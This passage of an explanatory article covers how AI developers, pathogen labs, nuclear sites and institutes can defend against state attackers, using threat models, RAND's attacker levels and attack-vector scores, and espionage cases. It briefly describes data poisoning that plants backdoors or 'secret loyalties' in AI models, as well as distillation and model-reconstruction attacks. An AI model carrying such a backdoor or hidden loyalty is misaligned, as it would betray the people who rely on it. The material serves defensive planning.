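# Defending high-consequence technologies against state attackers: threat models, security roles and preparation

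## What these organisations guard and who attacks them

Most organisations that suffer a break-in lose money, customer records or a few weeks of work, but a small number hold things whose theft or sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, such as plutonium, a dangerous virus or the files that make up a powerful AI model. Governments may badly want these things, to use them or to keep a rival from using them, and can spend years and very large sums on one target. Defending against such attackers is a specialised branch of security work. Its practitioners use much the same methods as other security staff, but they have to plan for an attacker that most companies can ignore.

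Four kinds of organisation need to defend against state attackers: companies that build the most capable AI models, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, nuclear sites, and small institutes whose research would be useful to people who might misuse it.

### What there is to take or break

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, guards its model weights above all else. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement and remove its safeguards. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

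The history of one model makes the danger of theft concrete. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, saying that it had found exploitable flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company let a small number of partners use the model to find and repair such flaws first. Anyone who stole the weights in those weeks would have had the tool before the rest of the world had the repairs. (How dangerous the later public version was is a matter of dispute, and Anthropic is among the disputants.)

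Besides weights, AI developers hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which are found in code, documents and people's heads. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that these secrets appeal to spies because AI is code that a thief can use quickly, whereas someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets still needs the resources to build the hardware. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), then on the staff of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that theft would make a malicious or careless group more likely to deploy advanced AI first. They also argued that it would intensify races between developers, leaving less time for safety checks.

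An attacker can also harm a developer without stealing anything. By slipping chosen examples into the training data, a saboteur may plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour) or a "secret loyalty" that makes the model work steadily towards the saboteur's goals. Militaries already use AI to help plan attacks, and programmers use it to write code for critical infrastructure. Tampering could do more damage than theft in these settings, because the owners would go on trusting the model.

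High-containment laboratories study pathogens that cause severe disease, using sealed doors and air filters to keep them from escaping. They guard their stocks of these pathogens and the records of how to grow, handle and alter them. Because microbes multiply, a thief needs very little, and the loss may never show up in an inventory. Sabotaging the containment could release a pathogen, and disclosing unpublished methods could save a weapons programme much trial and error.

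The most serious theft from a nuclear site would be of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, because producing that material is the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon. Here too, an attacker may prefer sabotage to theft. Disabling the cooling of a reactor or spent fuel pond can release radioactivity without the attacker removing any material. Sites also hold design information and their guards' plans, and disclosure of either makes theft and sabotage easier.

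Unlike the other organisations, the small institute may have no dangerous object on its premises. It might be a think tank, a university group or a funder. It holds hazardous information, meaning true and often well-intended knowledge that someone could use to do harm. Zabel and Muehlhauser give the example of a researcher who studies how countermeasures to different pathogens are developed. The researcher writes down weaknesses so that they can be fixed, but an attacker could use the same notes to find weaknesses to exploit. There is no real difference here between theft and disclosure. A saboteur might, for example, alter the analysis so that a government spends its money on the wrong defence.

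These assets differ in how a defender learns of a loss. Guards can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Defenders also cannot retrieve an idea once a rival has understood it.

### The terms defenders use

This work starts with a threat model, a written account of what the organisation must protect, who might attack it, by which routes, and which attacks the defence should stop. Suppose a four-person institute has drafted a report on gaps in a country's vaccine stocks. Its threat model might list the draft as the asset and a foreign weapons programme as the most likely serious attacker. The routes would include staff email, a shared online folder and a laptop left in a hotel. The staff might decide that they can stop remote intrusion and make a lost laptop harmless, but cannot stop an intelligence service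 from bribing one of them. Recording that limit is useful because it may persuade them to leave the most dangerous details out of the draft.

Security staff group possible harms by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and it fails when someone without permission opens an institute's draft. Integrity means that data and machines stay as their owners set them. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, violated the integrity of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings. Availability means that a system works when people need it, and a laboratory loses it when an attacker locks staff out of the controls for air pressure in the sealed rooms.

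An attack vector is a route by which an attacker can move towards the asset, and it need not involve a computer. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a story by Wall Street Journal reporters, opens with a scenario from OpenAI's staff training in which a spy keeps turning up at a playground with a child, befriends an employee who is there as a parent, and asks about work. The most prized technical vector is the zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet mitigated. Any flaw that Mythos found in a browser or operating system was a zero-day until the maker had a remedy for it.

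Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data from an organisation's systems. An engineer who copies confidential files to a personal cloud account has exfiltrated them, even if nobody else opens them. That engineer is also an insider, a person with legitimate access who misuses it. Insiders may act out of greed, grievance or fear. For example, a technician with a key to the freezer might take a vial because someone has threatened a relative.

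A state attacker is an intelligence service, a military unit or a group working for a government, able to pursue one chosen target for years. For example, a foreign service might place a recruit in a developer's graduate intake and wait for them to be promoted. Technical skill is becoming a poor way to recognise such attackers. Anthropic claims that individuals with AI tools can now work at that level (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). If the claim is right, patience, money and leverage over people distinguish a state better than technical skill does. The research organisation RAND grades attackers by such resources on a five-step scale of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

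Several of these terms depend on the difference between opportunistic and targeted attacks. Opportunistic attackers want money or access and do not much mind whose. A criminal group may scan millions of internet addresses for one unrepaired flaw, break in wherever it finds it, and demand a ransom. If one address resists, the group moves to the next, so an organisation gains a good deal by being harder to enter than its neighbours. Targeted attackers want what this particular organisation holds, and when one route fails they look for another. According to the same Mint story, OpenAI's trainers illustrate this persistence with a tale, possibly embellished, about a US diplomat in Russia. A foreign service sent a blond woman to his hotel room with champagne, and when he declined, it sent a redheaded woman and then a young man. Being harder to enter than its neighbours does not help an organisation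 against such an attacker if the neighbours do not have what the attacker wants.

### Who does the defending

Any sizeable organisation divides this work between security officers and security analysts. A security officer is responsible for all or part of the organisation's security, sets policy, and accepts or refuses risk. The most senior officer for information security is often called the chief information security officer. Security analysts collect and interpret evidence about attackers, systems or staff so that others can act on it. For example, an analyst may notice that one account has sent an unusual volume of files to an outside address, and work out whether that was a backup or a theft. An officer decides whether to bar all engineers from personal cloud accounts, knowing that the ban will slow some of them down. Together, officers and analysts build threat models, choose which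 defences to buy first, put them in place, maintain them and audit them. In a research organisation, they may also advise on which lines of research to pursue, given the risk the organisation is willing to bear, a task that Zabel and Muehlhauser include in their list.

### The public evidence of state interest

Claims of espionage may rest on court findings, official accusations or educated guesses, and these deserve very different weight in judging how much of this fear is based on real events.

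Courts have established a few cases. In 2022 a US jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He received 42 months in prison. The verdict ties a government to an insider at a technology company, but he sold personal data, which could not have caused a catastrophe in the sense meant here.

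The best-documented theft of AI knowledge was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began to found another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

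In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the prosecution had not produced enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Timing mattered because the judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerns what Ding had in mind while he was copying the files, and he applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, some months after the copying stopped. The trade-secret convictions stand, with a sentence of just under a year. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has meanwhile sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. The court has therefore found that an insider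 took knowledge that a state would value, but not that he took it for a state. The Wall Street Journal's account of spying on AI firms still describes Ding as convicted of giving the material to China.

Official accusations go much further than the convictions. Most of the recent ones concern distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The practice is often innocent. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) pointed out that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones, and that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. American companies object to rivals distilling their models in bulk and under false names. Fox News reported Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges out of its Claude models.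 Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns. According to PC Gamer, the Chinese embassy called the charge pure slander.

The most serious accusation came in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies and wrote that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises the agencies' position as tacit encouragement without direction from Beijing. Later that month OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of another campaign, but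 Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that it offered no hard evidence. Even if all these accusations are true, they describe companies sending questions to a service that is open to customers. That shows the models are worth a large, organised effort to imitate, but it is not evidence that an intelligence service has been inside a developer's network.

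Public knowledge of state attackers rests mostly on inference. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, told a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He may be right, but the figure only expresses his confidence and adds no evidence. Federal authorities have charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio in a conference room, but, as his lawyer stresses, he is not charged with stealing secrets or acting for a foreign power. Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with states use AI tools in their cyber operations, which does not necessarily mean that those groups steal the technology. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave only their impression that many national-security specialists in the biological field believe some states run bioweapons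 programmes today. The evidence about Stuxnet is stronger. Specialists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it.

The proven record is thin partly because cases can stay hidden. A successful spy leaves the victim unaware. A victim who does find out may stay silent to avoid alarming investors, and a government that finds out may keep the matter secret to protect its sources. The cases that reach criminal trial tend to involve individuals who were within reach of the police and used crude methods. Prosecutors said that Ding, for example, had an intern use his Google identity card so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China. Even so, he was still a Google employee in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer some eight months after his last uploads. A trained officer with a government's help should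 be harder to catch.

A lack of reported cases does not prove that there are hidden ones, and an argument that counts every missing case as well hidden could never be disproved. But attackers have a clear motive, and the defences are reportedly incomplete. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, citing two people who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level should stop attackers up to OC3, but not more capable ones.

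## How the threat model differs from that of an ordinary company

An ordinary company has a threat model, even if nobody has written it down. The company expects attacks from criminals who want money, and treats them as a business cost to keep within reason. This is sensible for most companies, but it leads to bad decisions when a loss could harm millions of people outside the company, or when the attacker is a state.

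### How a company sets its security budget

An ordinary company usually starts with its expected annual loss, which is the chance of an incident in a given year multiplied by the cost of the incident. If a retailer has a 10% chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost it $2 million, its expected loss is $200,000 a year. A measure that halves the chance saves $100,000 a year on average, so the retailer should buy it only if it costs less than that per year.

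Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this reasoning into a model that Active Cyber (2026) still describes as a widely applied benchmark. They describe a set of information by three numbers: the probability *t* that someone attacks it, the probability *v* that the attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on protection, and the loss *λ* that follows. They write *L* for *tλ*, so the expected loss without further spending is *vL*. If the firm spends an amount *z*, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S(z, v)*, and the net benefit is

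[*v* − *S(z, v)*] *L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending on security until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar buys a little less protection than the one before, so the firm reaches that point well before it has spent an amount equal to the whole expected loss.

In one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical cases, the potential loss *L* is $400,000 and any attack would succeed without further protection, so the expected loss is also $400,000. The first $100,000 of spending halves an attack's chance of success, which cuts the expected loss by $200,000. The next dollar would save slightly less than a dollar, so the firm stops there, at a quarter of the original expected loss. In both of the broad families of the function *S* that Gordon and Loeb examined, the best budget was always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

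They also found that a firm should sometimes spend nothing on its most exposed information. In the second family, with the same $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing when *v* is below about 10%, because the information is already safe enough, or when *v* is above about 70%, because protection is too expensive. Their example is a firm trying to sell one of its business units, where so many outsiders may know of the plan that keeping it quiet is hopeless.

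The 37% ceiling depends on how protection responds to spending. Mathematicians have since shown that it holds for a much larger set of functions relating the two, as Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) report in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, but under other assumptions the best budget can approach the whole expected loss. The model also covers only one threat in one period, and the firm's spending cannot change the probability of an attack. The firm is risk-neutral, so it regards a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equally bad. Gordon and Loeb knew that this would be unrealistic for very large losses, and wrote that their model was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic.

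A company then insures some of the risk that remains and accepts the rest. Insurance against state attacks has become less reliable. In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, announced that from March 2023 its standalone cyber policies must exclude losses from state-backed attacks unless it agreed otherwise. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) notes that policies written elsewhere may differ. According to *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Lloyd's, 2024), the strictest permitted clause excludes every state-backed attack, while others exclude only attacks that form part of a war or significantly impair a state. One policy might therefore cover a quiet peacetime theft that another excludes. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* reports that many versions of the clause are in use. Even when a policy pays, it covers the policyholder's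 losses but doesn't stop the thief from using what was stolen.

### When most of the harm falls on others

A company's managers may accept a risk because the company will bear the loss. That justification weakens when outsiders would bear most of the loss. Economists call this an externality.

Suppose an AI developer can pay $100 million for a measure that cuts the yearly chance of someone stealing its model weights from 2% to 0.5%. A theft would cost the developer $500 million in lost business and would cost society as a whole $50 billion. (These numbers are invented.) The measure lowers the chance of theft by 1.5 percentage points, so on average it saves the developer $7.5 million a year and society $750 million.

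If the $100 million is a one-off payment, the developer needs more than thirteen years to recover it, and the model will be obsolete long before then. Society recovers it in about seven weeks. If the developer pays $100 million every year, it loses $92.5 million a year on the measure, while society still gains a net $650 million a year.

The Gordon-Loeb ceiling also depends on whose losses are counted. Without the measure, the developer's expected loss is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year, so it should spend at most about $3.7 million a year. If society's losses are counted instead, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and the ceiling is about $368 million. A developer that followed the standard method with honest numbers would therefore turn down a measure whose benefit to society is several times its price.

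This does not justify every expensive precaution. If the measure worked only a tenth as well as its seller claimed, it would save society $75 million a year, which would still justify a single payment of $100 million but not a yearly one. Governments can also narrow the gap by using fines or legal liability to make the developer pay for some of the harm. In this example, the developer would have to bear about $6.7 billion of the loss before spending $100 million a year made financial sense for it. Fines and liability are limited, however, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

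The gap between an organisation's own loss and the harm to others may be even wider elsewhere. A laboratory could replace a stolen vial of virus cheaply, but an outbreak would harm people with no connection to the laboratory. A small institute might suffer little more than embarrassment if a draft leaked. Even an AI developer keeps its model after a theft and can go on selling access to it, so it may lose much less than the model cost to train.

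RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, accepts that organisations can reasonably set their own security requirements when mainly their own finances are at stake. It argues that this becomes a problem when a failure would harm society, because organisations can reach wildly different conclusions about how much security is enough. A security officer who accepts a remaining risk in that situation accepts it for people who have no say in the matter, and so needs to record the reasons in a form that outsiders, such as a regulator, can examine and challenge. Unlike the firm in Gordon and Loeb's second family, the officer also cannot write off a badly exposed asset. If protecting it is too expensive, the remaining choice is whether to create or keep it at all.

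Planning for the average loss also makes little sense for a catastrophe. A shop chain that loses a little to theft every month can budget for the average, but a society faces too few disasters for the losses to average out. Gordon and Loeb note that the best level of spending rises if the decision-maker is risk-averse, though they did not work out by how much.

### What changes when the attacker is a state

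Many companies judge their security by comparing it with that of similar companies, which helps only against opportunistic attackers. Schneier (2011), in *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*, argued that only the absolute level of security matters against an advanced persistent threat, the security industry's name for a skilled attacker who keeps pursuing one target. In a later essay on the Sony attack, he wrote that a company's security must exceed such attackers' skills and often does not.

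Being better protected than the rest of the industry is weak evidence that an organisation can keep out a state attacker. If every AI developer has weak protection, an intelligence service may still find it easy to break into the best protected one. The defender has to name the attackers the organisation means to stop and test its defences against what those attackers can do.

Recovery is also much less useful. A company with good backups can rebuild its systems after a ransomware attack, but backups can't undo the theft of a secret. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Backups help against sabotage if the owner knows when the tampering began and has a copy from before then. For secrets, the defender has to spend more of the budget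 on preventing theft and detecting it while it is under way. There is some hope of catching a theft of model weights in progress, since the files can run to terabytes and take time to move. A model's design, however, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building.

The chance of an attack is also harder to estimate. A bank can use last year's card fraud to help estimate this year's, because customers complain when money goes missing. Known cases of espionage are a poorer guide, since successful ones can stay hidden. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security specialists it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, but if it is even roughly right, counting publicly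 known attacks underestimates the chance of one.

Because thefts are rare, their probability would be hard to estimate from past cases even if every one came to light. An organisation with a 2% yearly chance of theft has about an 82% chance of avoiding theft for ten years, compared with about 95% if the yearly chance is 0.5%. A security officer therefore learns little from ten years without a theft about whether the $100 million measure is needed or has worked. The officer has to rely on expert judgement, but RAND's experts agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can. It is safer to work with a range of probabilities and prefer measures that are worth buying across most of it.

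A state can attack through more than the software flaws and stolen passwords that ordinary companies mostly focus on. RAND's list of attack vectors includes bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, tampering with a supplier's product and walking into a building. Some of these are cheap. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

A strong defence on one route does not make up for a weak one on another. Suppose an attacker has a 1% yearly chance of getting in through software and a 1% chance of getting in by bribing an employee. A measure that cuts the software figure to 0.1% would lower the total from about 2% to 1.1% if the attacker's behaviour stayed the same. But an attacker who was dividing its effort between the two routes may now put all of it into bribery, and the total may hardly fall. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the threat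 does not respond to the defence. When economists add an attacker who does respond, the best level of spending can be well above Gordon and Loeb's figure. The threat model has to cover hiring, buildings and purchasing as well as computers, so the security officer needs authority outside the IT department.

The last difference is that a state may be able to attack another target at little extra cost. Defenders often compare the cost of breaking in with what the target is worth to the attacker. RAND gives the example of an estimate that a flaw allowing an attacker to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. By that comparison, a target worth $100,000 is safe from anyone who would need such a flaw. That may hold for a criminal who would have to buy the flaw for a single job. But a state may already own the flaw and have the staff and equipment to use it, and it may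 have paid for all of them with other targets in mind. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense alone set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

The relevant cost is therefore the marginal cost, the extra cost of attacking one more target. If an intelligence service has paid $500,000 for a flaw and used it against fifty targets, the average cost is $10,000 each, but the fifty-first attack requires only some staff time and risks exposure. Each use gives somebody a chance to notice the flaw and have it repaired, and the service then loses it for every future operation. The service thus has reason to save its best tools for the targets it cares about most, which may well include a frontier AI developer or a weapons laboratory. Defenders therefore can't treat the market price of an exploit as a measure of their safety. Good detection also helps to deter attacks, because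 the attacker risks losing a valuable tool.

### The case that the work is much the same

The same RAND study provides some of the best evidence on the other side. Many of its experts independently raised the importance of modern, well-implemented security foundations, and the others overwhelmingly agreed. These are the ordinary systems that let a security team see what is happening on its network, control who can do what, and respond when something goes wrong. The experts also largely agreed about what belongs in the lower two of RAND's five security levels, but they disagreed about the upper two. Some thought the third level would already be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

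Many serious breaches also begin with simple methods. The break-in at LastPass, which stores other people's passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer that could have been fixed with an update released more than two years earlier. The SamSam ransomware, which criminals used between 2015 and 2018, relied on flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. Spies use simple methods too. RAND attributes Operation Aurora, which compromised the trade secrets of Google and other American companies, to a targeted phishing campaign. InformationWeek's *Advanced Persistent Threats Get More Respect* says that targeted attackers typically use unsophisticated techniques. They study the victim carefully and move slowly, and they may need to trick only one employee.

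Companies' claims that a state breached them also warrant suspicion, because being breached by a foreign intelligence service is less embarrassing than being breached by a teenager. Bellovin (2012) remarked in *Types of Attack* that any high-end company that suffers a break-in wants to blame an advanced persistent threat.

80,000 Hours, which recruits for the field, likewise writes that the daily work of AI security "still resembles conventional infosec" in its methods and mindset, and that an experienced security specialist can learn what they need to know about AI on the job. Chaver, who also recruits for the field and works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), sees it as an advantage that security specialists have already developed many of the techniques the field needs.

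All this is good evidence for getting the ordinary measures right first. A state has no reason to risk a valuable tool on an organisation it can enter with a phishing email, and closing the easy routes forces it to take more risk or give up. The evidence that ordinary measures are enough is much weaker. Simple methods may be overrepresented among known breaches because crude attacks are easier to discover. RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. 80,000 Hours agrees that the field needs new techniques, and Chaver warns of a large gap between what customers now want to buy and the protection that RAND's highest security level requires. If Chaver is right, defenders cannot count on the market to develop the missing tools.

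Protecting an ordinary company and protecting a high-consequence technology from state attackers begin with much the same tasks, so an analyst could move from one to the other without learning a new profession. They differ mainly in the assumptions that determine when the defender has done enough.

| Question | Ordinary company | High-consequence organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose losses count? | Its own | Its own and those of outsiders |
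| What is secure enough? | Harder to rob than similar companies | Able to stop the attackers named in the threat model |
| What can it restore after a breach? | Most systems and data | Systems and data, but not a lost secret |
| What does a quiet year show? | Losses were probably low | Very little |
| Which routes need defending? | Mainly software, email and passwords | Those, plus staff, buildings and suppliers |
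| What does an attack cost the attacker? | Roughly the market price of the tools | Staff time and the risk of exposing tools it already owns |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | Managers, for the company | Managers, with reasons that outsiders can examine |
| Where does the work begin? | Ordinary foundations | The same foundations |

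## Building the threat model step by step

A security officer can write a useful threat model in a few pages, and a four-person institute may need only one. The officer works through seven questions:

1. What are the assets, and where is every copy of them?
2. What must not happen to each asset?
3. Which attackers should the defence stop?
4. By which routes could they reach the asset?
5. How feasible is each route for each attacker?
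6. What does the threat model leave out?
7. Which events should trigger a revision?

The order matters because each answer narrows the next question. Staff usually have to go back at least once, often because someone listing routes remembers a copy that nobody had recorded.

### Assets, copies and unacceptable outcomes

The list of assets should come from the people who use them. A network diagram shows where the organisation meant to keep its model weights, but the engineers who train, test and demonstrate the model know where the files were copied. An AI developer might find weights on its training cluster, at two sites that serve customers, in a backup, and on the server of a contractor who once tested the model. A pathogen laboratory would list the vials in its freezers, the samples it sent to collaborators and the genetic sequences on its computers.

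Research knowledge spreads to more places than model weights do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its study of model weights, mentions email attachments, chat logs, notebooks on personal devices, abandoned branches of code, and drafts of conference talks and grant applications.

The list should also include a system's inputs and outputs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, classifies both as critical assets. An attacker could poison a model's inputs, and a rival could use its outputs to distil or reverse-engineer it.

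The officer writes next to each asset what must not happen to it. Entries such as "nobody outside the company obtains a full copy of the weights" and "nobody alters the training data without our noticing within a day" give staff specific requirements to design for, unlike "the weights are highly sensitive". Each entry should also describe the harm to outsiders, because the firm's own loss is the wrong measure of the damage.

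These sentences affect the budget. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a developer follows some of the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. How many depends on whether the developer is guarding only against theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage and theft of ideas.

### Choosing the attackers

At nuclear sites, an authority describes the attacker that the guards must defeat, but most other organisations have to define their own. Naming a hostile country is not specific enough, because a state spends far more on some operations than on others. RAND's scale of operational capacity therefore grades operations rather than countries.

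| Level and RAND's title | Comparable to, at most | Starting position | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
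| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
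| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The figures describe how capable an operation is, so an OC4 operation need not employ a hundred people. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. This is one reason why a defence's success against ordinary espionage may be little evidence that it would withstand a state's highest-priority operations.

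OC3 includes both a criminal gang attacking from outside and a senior researcher attacking from inside. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, but the two defences only partly overlap, so a developer that claims to be safe against OC3 should say whether it means both. A state that bribes the researcher adds its own money, training and patience to the researcher's access, so that operation belongs higher on the scale.

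To choose a level, the officer asks how badly a state would want the asset. States have plenty of capacity. RAND cites reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and estimates that the leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. These figures don't show which targets a state would choose. Thiergart and colleagues plan for OC5 because they are considering a developer close to fully automating AI research, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or stop that work. A think tank with one sensitive draft is very unlikely to face a billion-dollar operation, though a routine one is plausible.

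### Listing the routes and judging their feasibility

For model weights, the officer can start from RAND's 2024 study, which lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

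The researchers listed a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. They also listed it if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that were not public.

The experts then helped score how feasible each vector was at each level of operational capacity. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%, with equal bands in between. The researchers circulated draft scores, asked for objections and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores in person. They encouraged the experts to focus on scores they thought were wrong, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Each published score is a rounded summary of the experts' opinions, excluding any claims that known cases contradicted.

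The imagined victim is an average technology company with only the most common security measures, plus any defence that the vector being scored is meant to defeat, such as tamper-resistant hardware. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The score also reflects how willing the attacker is to accept the cost and risk.

The table gives one vector from each of the nine categories, with the scores that RAND published.

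| Category | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a flaw that the victim has not repaired, though a remedy exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting a flaw in its code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
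| AI-specific attacks | Tampering with machine-learning software at its source | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | Reaching devices outside the premises | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Compromising equipment or services the victim uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

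An amateur has roughly an even chance of tricking somebody at an average company, but only a state could realistically plant a job candidate. RAND writes that eight attack vectors are probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table lists nine: planted candidates, financial or legal leverage over the organisation, armed break-ins, military takeover, defeating physical access controls, breaking into protected hardware, deliberate backdoors in security products, reading signals that leak from equipment, and reconstructing a model from its answers. A developer that aims to stop only OC3 attackers might leave all nine out of its threat model.

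An officer should use RAND's scores to decide which routes deserve attention, then judge the feasibility of those routes again for the organisation's own defences. The scores are too rough to serve as measurements. RAND gives two slightly inconsistent definitions of them, once as the chance that an arbitrary attacker at a given level succeeds and once as the chance that the most capable attacker at that level does.

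The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their views varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual access to networks. They differed most over signals leaking from equipment and over whether attackers have a ready stock of zero-days. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. The experts also shared a concern about insiders. An officer could therefore reasonably trust the scores for ordinary digital attacks more than the others, although a state may well prefer one of the disputed routes.

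Errors in the scores are more likely to understate the threat than to overstate it. Many operations by capable states stay secret, and RAND gives many examples of states that were using a new kind of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered it, so some routes are probably missing from every public list. The analysis also assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A developer whose own government may use its powers against domestic companies is in a much worse position.

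The scores also treat each route separately, while a real intruder usually combines several. A spy might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to reach a server, and then find an old backup there. If each step has a 60% chance of success and the steps are independent, all three succeed about 22% of the time. The defender can gain a lot by finding a step that many attacks share, such as moving a very large file out of the building, and making that step hard.

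### Many attempts

A small chance of success per operation can become a large one over several years. If each operation has a chance *p* of success and there are *n* independent operations, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

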